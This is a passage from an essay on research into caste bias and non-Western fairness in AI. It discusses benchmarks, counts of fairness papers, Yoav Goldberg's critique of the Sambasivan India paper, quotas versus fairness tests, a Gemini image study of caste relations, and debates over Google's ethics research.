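score(profile, Brahmin) = score(the same profile, Dalit)

A site can make sure it passes by ignoring the caste field. But surnames and home towns may still affect the score. Finding out whether they disadvantage real Dalit users would require knowing who those users are, so Ghosh's warning applies again.

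These studies give accountability the least attention. They test models from outside, mostly in made-up situations. Nawale and colleagues propose no remedies. Naik and colleagues cite one audit of recommendations on Indian matrimonial sites, but say that audits of real platforms are still needed to learn whether such scores affect who gets seen and contacted. The benchmarks would not have helped the sanitation workers in the India paper, who objected to their employers tracking them at all.

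### Beyond India and into policy

The India paper's title refers to India and "beyond", but there is little evidence of uptake elsewhere. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared Stable Diffusion's images of people from 13 countries in the Global South with its images of Americans, Britons and Australians. They prompted it to show people in activities such as cooking, hiking and working, and measured how similar each picture was to the country's basic image. Similarity averaged 0.74 for the Global South and 0.40 for the other three countries. Mexicans still wore sombreros when the activity changed, and Egyptians wore pharaonic headcloths on aeroplanes, while Americans' clothes changed to suit the activity.

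Their introduction cites the India paper only in a list of research on non-Western users. Their main comparison is between nationalities, whereas the India paper calls for research on divisions within a society. They do this for India, by caste, religion and region, and for Indigenous people in the United States and Australia. For countries such as Egypt and Honduras, the main comparison covers only how the generator depicts the nationality as a whole. Finding the equivalents of caste there would take interviews like those Sambasivan and her co-authors conducted in India.

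There is even less evidence of influence on government policy. None of these caste-bias studies cites a law, standard or government guideline that draws on the India paper. The clearest case of either 2021 paper changing written guidance is the PAIR Guidebook, which is advice from Google, where Sambasivan worked.

This doesn't show that governments ignored the two papers, since bias researchers have little reason to trace the sources of policy documents. Better evidence would come from citations in documents such as the bias guidance of NIST, the US standards agency, or the responsible AI papers of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. Similar wording would not be enough, because advice that agencies check their data or consider local conditions could have come from many places, including the older work on data quality that the data-centric AI movement drew on. Even a citation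 might support only a general remark about bad data, not a requirement that agencies have to follow.

Companies outside India have little legal incentive to test for caste bias. As Ghosh points out, India's constitution protects people against caste discrimination, but few other jurisdictions do so explicitly. In 2023, Seattle became the first American city to ban caste discrimination, and Britain's Equality Act does not explicitly ban it. A developer that tests only for the categories protected by American federal law could therefore leave caste out, even if India is one of its largest markets.

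## Objections to the framing: the West, India, quotas and caste

The India paper argues from four premises: that fairness research is Western, that India differs from the West in ways that matter, that India has its own ideas of justice, and that decolonial and anti-caste thought can explain how AI does harm there. Decolonial analysis looks for the lasting effects of colonial rule on knowledge and power, and anti-caste thought aims to end caste, not only soften its effects. Critics have disputed all four premises. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2021) responded in detail to the preprint in January, weeks before the conference. He thought the paper was important and urged people to read it, but his main complaint was that it didn't go far enough.

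### Is fairness research Western?

Sambasivan and her co-authors found only one substantive study of a non-Western setting among 138 FAccT papers. Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *WEIRD FAccTs*, looked instead at whose data researchers used. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They reviewed 416 papers from 2018 to 2022 and could identify the participants' countries in 128. Of these, 84% used only Western participants and 63% used only Americans. Nine papers (7%) used only non-Western participants.

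Much of the reliance on American data comes from the habit of reusing existing datasets. Ninety of the 128 papers used only existing datasets, and the two most popular, one of income records and one of criminal risk scores, are both American. A researcher in Delhi who tests a new method on the income records therefore adds to the number of studies based on American data.

Septiandri and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of "Western" oversimplifies. They took it from Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations, which makes Japan and South Korea non-Western. The figure for American participants does not depend on this definition, and it supports Goldberg's argument that "US" could replace "West" almost everywhere in the India paper. That paper's legal examples are American civil rights and housing law, though its remarks on philosophy refer to Aristotle and the Enlightenment.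 The label matters to people in Poland or Portugal because it implies that existing methods already suit them.

Most of the research in these counts came out too early for the India paper to have influenced it. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) is a newer count of 692 papers on AI bias, nearly all published since 2015. Researchers in the United States were first authors of 48.7% of these papers, and of 58.3% of those in general fairness research, which supplies definitions and methods to the rest of the field. Researchers in India were first authors of 20 of the 692 papers, about 3%. The databases over-represent English-language work from richer countries, so the true gap may be smaller. The totals also combine papers from before and after 2021, so they cannot show whether these shares changed after that year.

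*15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), which tracks the field over time, found that institutions in the Global South produced only about 5% of the papers in earlier years but a noticeably larger share in 2023. The review's definition of the Global South includes China, so the increase may not have come from India, and no evidence links it to the India paper.

Fairness research may be less geographically narrow than the rest of AI. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) compared leading researchers across topics in language processing and found more continents represented in fairness-related topics than in others. The numbers are tiny, however, with only two African researchers in the dataset.

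These counts support the premise about people and data, but they don't measure researchers' assumptions. A team in Bengaluru can test fairness for American groups, and the India paper came from a team with a Californian address. The name test on MuRIL is better evidence about methods, because using an American list of names produced the wrong result for an Indian model.

### Is India different?

Goldberg wrote of the problems the paper describes that "you could sub any country here, even European ones". He argued that every country has its own social divisions, that postcodes reveal different things in different places, and that privileged people almost everywhere build apps for people like themselves. He also doubted that American data was much less distorted than Indian data. He thought all this strengthened the paper's case, and he wished the paper had presented the problem as universal.

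Sambasivan and colleagues write that their concerns "may certainly be true of other countries", and they repeat the point in their conclusion. The disagreement over whether these concerns are specific to India is therefore mostly about emphasis, but the paper seldom separates what is peculiar to India from what is common elsewhere.

A British case helps to separate the two. When the pandemic prevented students from sitting A-levels, the British school-leaving exams, an algorithm predicted their grades. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* describes research on its effects in Bangladesh, where some schools also use these exams. The algorithm relied on mock exams, which were uncommon there, so students had to take hurriedly arranged tests. It also used each school's past results. Where a school had no digital records, the algorithm often substituted international averages, which were lower than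 the school's real results.

The faulty assumptions here were British, so "US" is too narrow a replacement for "West". But the students were Bangladeshi, and the failure had nothing to do with caste or Indian institutions. Goldberg is right about the kind of problem involved.

Auditors still need local knowledge. The India Forum's *Algorithms Don't Need Your Surname to Guess Your Caste. That's a Problem* (2026) argues that hiring software can infer caste after an employer removes surnames, by combining details such as address, school and father's occupation. It notes that researchers have described similar patterns in Europe. But the clues differ. In India, a small-town school in the central government's network, a father in a junior government job and a two-year gap after school together suggest that a candidate is more likely to belong to a group with reserved places. A European auditor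 would have little reason to suspect that combination. The article explains how such inference could happen, but it reports no test of an Indian hiring system and so doesn't show how often it does.

Lack of access is much worse in some places than in others, even if it is a universal problem, as Goldberg believed. People often call a model a black box when they can see its outputs but not its reasons. One technology policy researcher told Sambasivan and colleagues that in India even the outputs might be unavailable. Without them, nobody can calculate approval rates for any group.

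### Are reservations a distinct idea of justice?

Goldberg's larger objection was that the paper adapts the technical details to India but keeps the ethics of American fairness research. He agreed that most fairness algorithms cannot handle reservations, but saw this as a difference in law, since India allows or requires quotas and the United States forbids them. He thought the reasoning behind quotas, that society should correct for systemic oppression, was already standard at FAccT.

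A quota can conflict with a fairness test. For example, a hypothetical college has 100 places, reserves 15 for Dalits and receives 200 qualified applicants, 20 of them Dalits.

Equal opportunity: 10 of 20 Dalits admitted (50%); 90 of 180 others (50%)

Reservation: 15 of 20 Dalits admitted (75%); 85 of 180 others (47%)

The college cannot satisfy both rules, but a programmer can add the 15 places to a model as a constraint without needing a new theory of justice. Quotas have also been used outside India. In a footnote, Sambasivan and colleagues mention American quotas for Black workers under the New Deal and discriminatory quotas against Jewish university applicants.

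The case for a distinct idea of justice has to rest on the reasons for a quota. Fairness researchers often draw on the American philosopher John Rawls, who held, roughly, that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. The India paper describes reservations as repair for centuries of subordination. It also says that B. R. Ambedkar (1891–1956), the leader whose ideas dominate Dalit politics, had an idea of social justice distinct from Rawls's. Helping the worst-off and repairing past wrongs can lead to different decisions. If the last place could go to a poor upper-caste applicant or a better-off Dalit one, concern for the worst-off may favour the poor applicant, while repair may favour the Dalit applicant. The paper doesn't discuss such conflicts or develop the contrast with Rawls.

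The same is true of its evidence from psychology, a study of children in seven societies, including India and the United States. Children in all seven came to dislike receiving less than another child, but Western children were more likely to dislike receiving more. The study suggests that ideas of fairness vary, but it gives little guidance on admissions or loans. Goldberg had hoped for more on this subject.

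Goldberg also pointed out that Indians disagree about reservations. A correspondent who admitted to coming from a privileged caste told him that some opponents appeal to individual equality, while others fear that quotas entrench caste. The correspondent added that even Ambedkar had advocated them as a temporary measure. As far as Goldberg knew, private employers did not have to use quotas, which leaves a developer unsure what to build for.

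Indians disagree about reservations, as quotas are known in India, and this exposes a gap in the paper's evidence. The respondents who brought up reservations all worked with marginalised communities or on social justice, and the paper cites studies in which quotas redistributed resources successfully but omits the case against them. Quotas can still be an Indian idea of justice despite the disagreement, since people contest most ideas of justice.

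Goldberg was less sure about the paper's feminist and decolonial approach. He suspected that it might itself be a Western import, but said he didn't know and wanted to hear from Indian scholars. The paper has a reasonable answer, since it draws on South Asian feminists who criticise Western feminists for seeing other women as helpless victims. It also follows Ambedkar in linking caste to the control of women. Its decolonial ideas come from Latin American and African scholars, so they are imports, though not from the West. Dalit feminists such as Rege have made a more awkward criticism, acknowledged in one of the paper's footnotes, that postcolonial feminism neglects caste.

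Goldberg's request for an explicit ethical framework is harder to answer. He wanted authors to say whether they aim to close gaps between groups, raise total welfare or help whoever is worst off, and how they rank different harms. The India paper names its sources of inspiration, but the college in the example couldn't use them to decide which rule to follow.

### Caste as a category and as a relation

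Fairness research may have more to learn from Ambedkar's account of caste as "graded inequality" than from quotas. In an interview with Logic, a technology magazine, the anti-caste scholar Murali Shanmugavelan explains that each caste group defends its position by excluding others, so caste is not a simple split between high and low. A test that compares only Dalits with Brahmins would miss most of the boundaries between groups.

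Singh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Categories of Caste*, make a related criticism of earlier AI research. Most studies treat caste as a category: each person has one, a surname may reveal it, and researchers compare how a model treats different castes. Singh and colleagues want to study caste as a relation, meaning how people rank one another in everyday life. A household might let a lower-caste worker clean the bathroom but not enter the kitchen, for example. The difference between the two approaches can be put like this:

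Category: compare the picture of A with the picture of B

Relation: compare A when shown with B and A when shown with C

They chose 16 names: some associated with upper castes, some with lower castes, some with ambiguous surnames and some with no surname. The list included Muslim and Christian names. In December 2025 they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash image model to show these people in six settings: food, education, neighbourhood, migration, worship and work. For each setting they made one picture of each person alone and two of every possible pair, using a different prompt each time:

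6 × (16 + 120 + 120) = 1,536 images

Some results resembled those of earlier studies. One upper-caste woman stood smiling in a clean street, while a person with a lower-caste name held a broom in a dirty one. The new results came from pictures of pairs. When asked to show two upper-caste people eating, Gemini seated them at the same table. When it paired the same upper-caste woman with a lower-caste person, she ate in a clean home and the other person ate in a village shack. In some pictures of worship that included a lower-caste name, a small village or street temple replaced the large one. Among people without surnames, some did manual work and others stood idle in clean clothes.

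Singh and colleagues call the underlying pattern "Brahmanical Normativity", meaning everyday practices of judging people's moral worth by caste while making the Brahmin's position seem natural. They suggest that researchers also ask why a model never shows a Brahmin cleaning toilets.

The evidence is suggestive but limited. Each prompt produced only one picture for each person or pair, and image generators' output varies between attempts, so a second attempt might have put everyone at the same table. The researchers interpreted the pictures in discussion and wrote detailed notes on a subset, but did not report how often each pattern occurred. The text and captions are sometimes inconsistent about whose picture is shown.

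The prompts may also have influenced the results. The meal prompts asked for each person's "respective food", which encourages separate scenes, and told Gemini to choose from a traditional Hindu classification of foods. The wording was the same for both pairs, so it cannot explain the difference between them, but it may have introduced caste into the images. Names also indicate region and religion, and Gemini may have been responding to either when it put a Christian without a surname beside fishing boats in Kerala.

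Singh and colleagues studied only one model, leaving out DALL-E because it cost about twice as much per image. They also acknowledge that names are a kind of category, and propose prompts without names. Categories can still reveal relations. In the matrimonial study by Naik and colleagues, ratings depended on the distance between two people's castes.

Singh and colleagues object more specifically that the India paper takes an anti-caste approach but relies on a post-colonial understanding of caste. In that understanding, British rule did much to turn caste into a fixed set of categories, as officials used surveys to sort varied local hierarchies into one administrative system. Singh and colleagues agree that this happened but stress that caste is far older. They warn that dominant-caste groups in India now use decolonial language to present caste-based ideas as native tradition. A project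 that removed only Western influence from AI could help those groups.

Sambasivan and colleagues had already answered the historical objection in the India paper. They write that for Ambedkar and Periyar E. V. Ramasamy, another anti-caste leader, "colonialism predates the British era". On this view, decolonisation begins with removing the influence and privileges of dominant castes. They credit these points to Shanmugavelan, who told Logic that caste is not a British invention.

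The charge is stronger against the rest of the paper. Its introduction describes colonialism mainly as something outsiders do to poorer countries, and its table of groups treats caste as a category, with a population share and a list of proxies. But the paper also describes trackers that gave dominant-caste supervisors power over sanitation workers, a clear case of caste as a relation. Later researchers mostly built on the table, so the criticism fits the caste-bias benchmarks better than the India paper.

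### Who speaks, and for whom?

Three of the India paper's authors are Indian and two are white, and none claims to speak from an oppressed position. They thank Shanmugavelan for educating them about anti-caste politics, and name him and Suraj Yengde, a Dalit scholar, among the experts they consulted. They thus drew on Dalit thought through interviews and advice, and decided themselves how to interpret it.

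Sagar Kamble, a doctoral student in political theory in Mumbai, objects to that arrangement in general in *Caste-Based Discrimination in AI Algorithms*. Kamble values Dalits' accounts of discrimination but wants Dalits and other oppressed castes to lead the science as well. Shanmugavelan (2022), in *The Case for Critical Caste and Technology Studies*, indicates how little research on caste there was. A review of 360,000 records in a database of media and communication research found 13 articles that considered caste. Neither writer discusses the India paper, and direct responses to it from Dalit scholars are hard to find.

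Singh and colleagues made their own caste positions part of the research. At family gatherings, one of the first two authors sat with everyone else, while the other often had to sit in a place set aside for their caste. The team used such experiences to choose names and settings. The experiences also helped them look for separate seating in the images, which they would not have thought to do from a list of surnames, though this doesn't make their reading of the images correct.

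Giving communities more control doesn't settle who should speak for them. Gandu and Gautam (2025) spent two years working with a non-profit organisation in southern India that supports women facing domestic abuse or mental health crises. During the design work, they found that practices there upheld caste hierarchies. Designers who simply follow a community's priorities may strengthen the people who already dominate it. The India paper calls for empowering communities but doesn't address this problem.

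Another objection concerns the India paper's connection to Google. Goldberg accused Google's ethics researchers, as an institution, of "ethics-washing", or doing ethical work that improves a company's image while distracting from its conduct. He called the India paper a prime example because it was good research that had nothing to do with Google's products and could have come from any university. Six weeks earlier, Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's AI ethics team who had just left after a dispute over a paper on large language models, had told MIT Technology Review (2020) that the company's talk of diversity was full of "hypocrisy". Google also publicised Sambasivan's research in a profile, *What drives Nithya Sambasivan’s fight for fairness*.

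Publicity shows that Google could benefit from the research, but it doesn't show that Google commissioned it for that purpose. Later events also count against the charge, since the data cascades study changed Google's guidebook for developers and MuRIL, which did badly in the name test, was Google's own model. However, MuRIL was a research model rather than a major product, so the work did not amount to the audits that Goldberg wanted.

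A company's publications may reveal little about its workplace. In 2022, Google cancelled a talk on caste by Thenmozhi Soundararajan, head of the Dalit civil rights group Equality Labs. According to Quartz's *Google scrapped a talk on caste bias*, seven employees had complained, some saying the discussion put their lives at risk. Tanuja Gupta, the manager who had invited her, resigned. Equality Labs (2022) accused opponents of spreading disinformation and called the cancellation unlawful; Google pointed to its policy against retaliation and discrimination. Some employees had described caste equity as "reverse discrimination" because of India's quotas, according to a Washington Post report cited in South Asian Today's *Caste discrimination at US companies grows with the growing South Asian diaspora*. Sambasivan and her co-authors were not responsible for any of this, but their research on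 India had evidently not persuaded everyone at Google.

Goldberg proposed that Google's ethics team work like a security team, checking products privately and publishing nothing. That might fix more faults in Google's systems, but it would leave outsiders unable to judge the work, and Google is already a large presence in the field. Shrestha and colleagues found that Google contributed more authors to general fairness research than any other institution, although Carnegie Mellon University led when they counted only first authors. Sambasivan and her co-authors do not appear to have published a reply to Goldberg.
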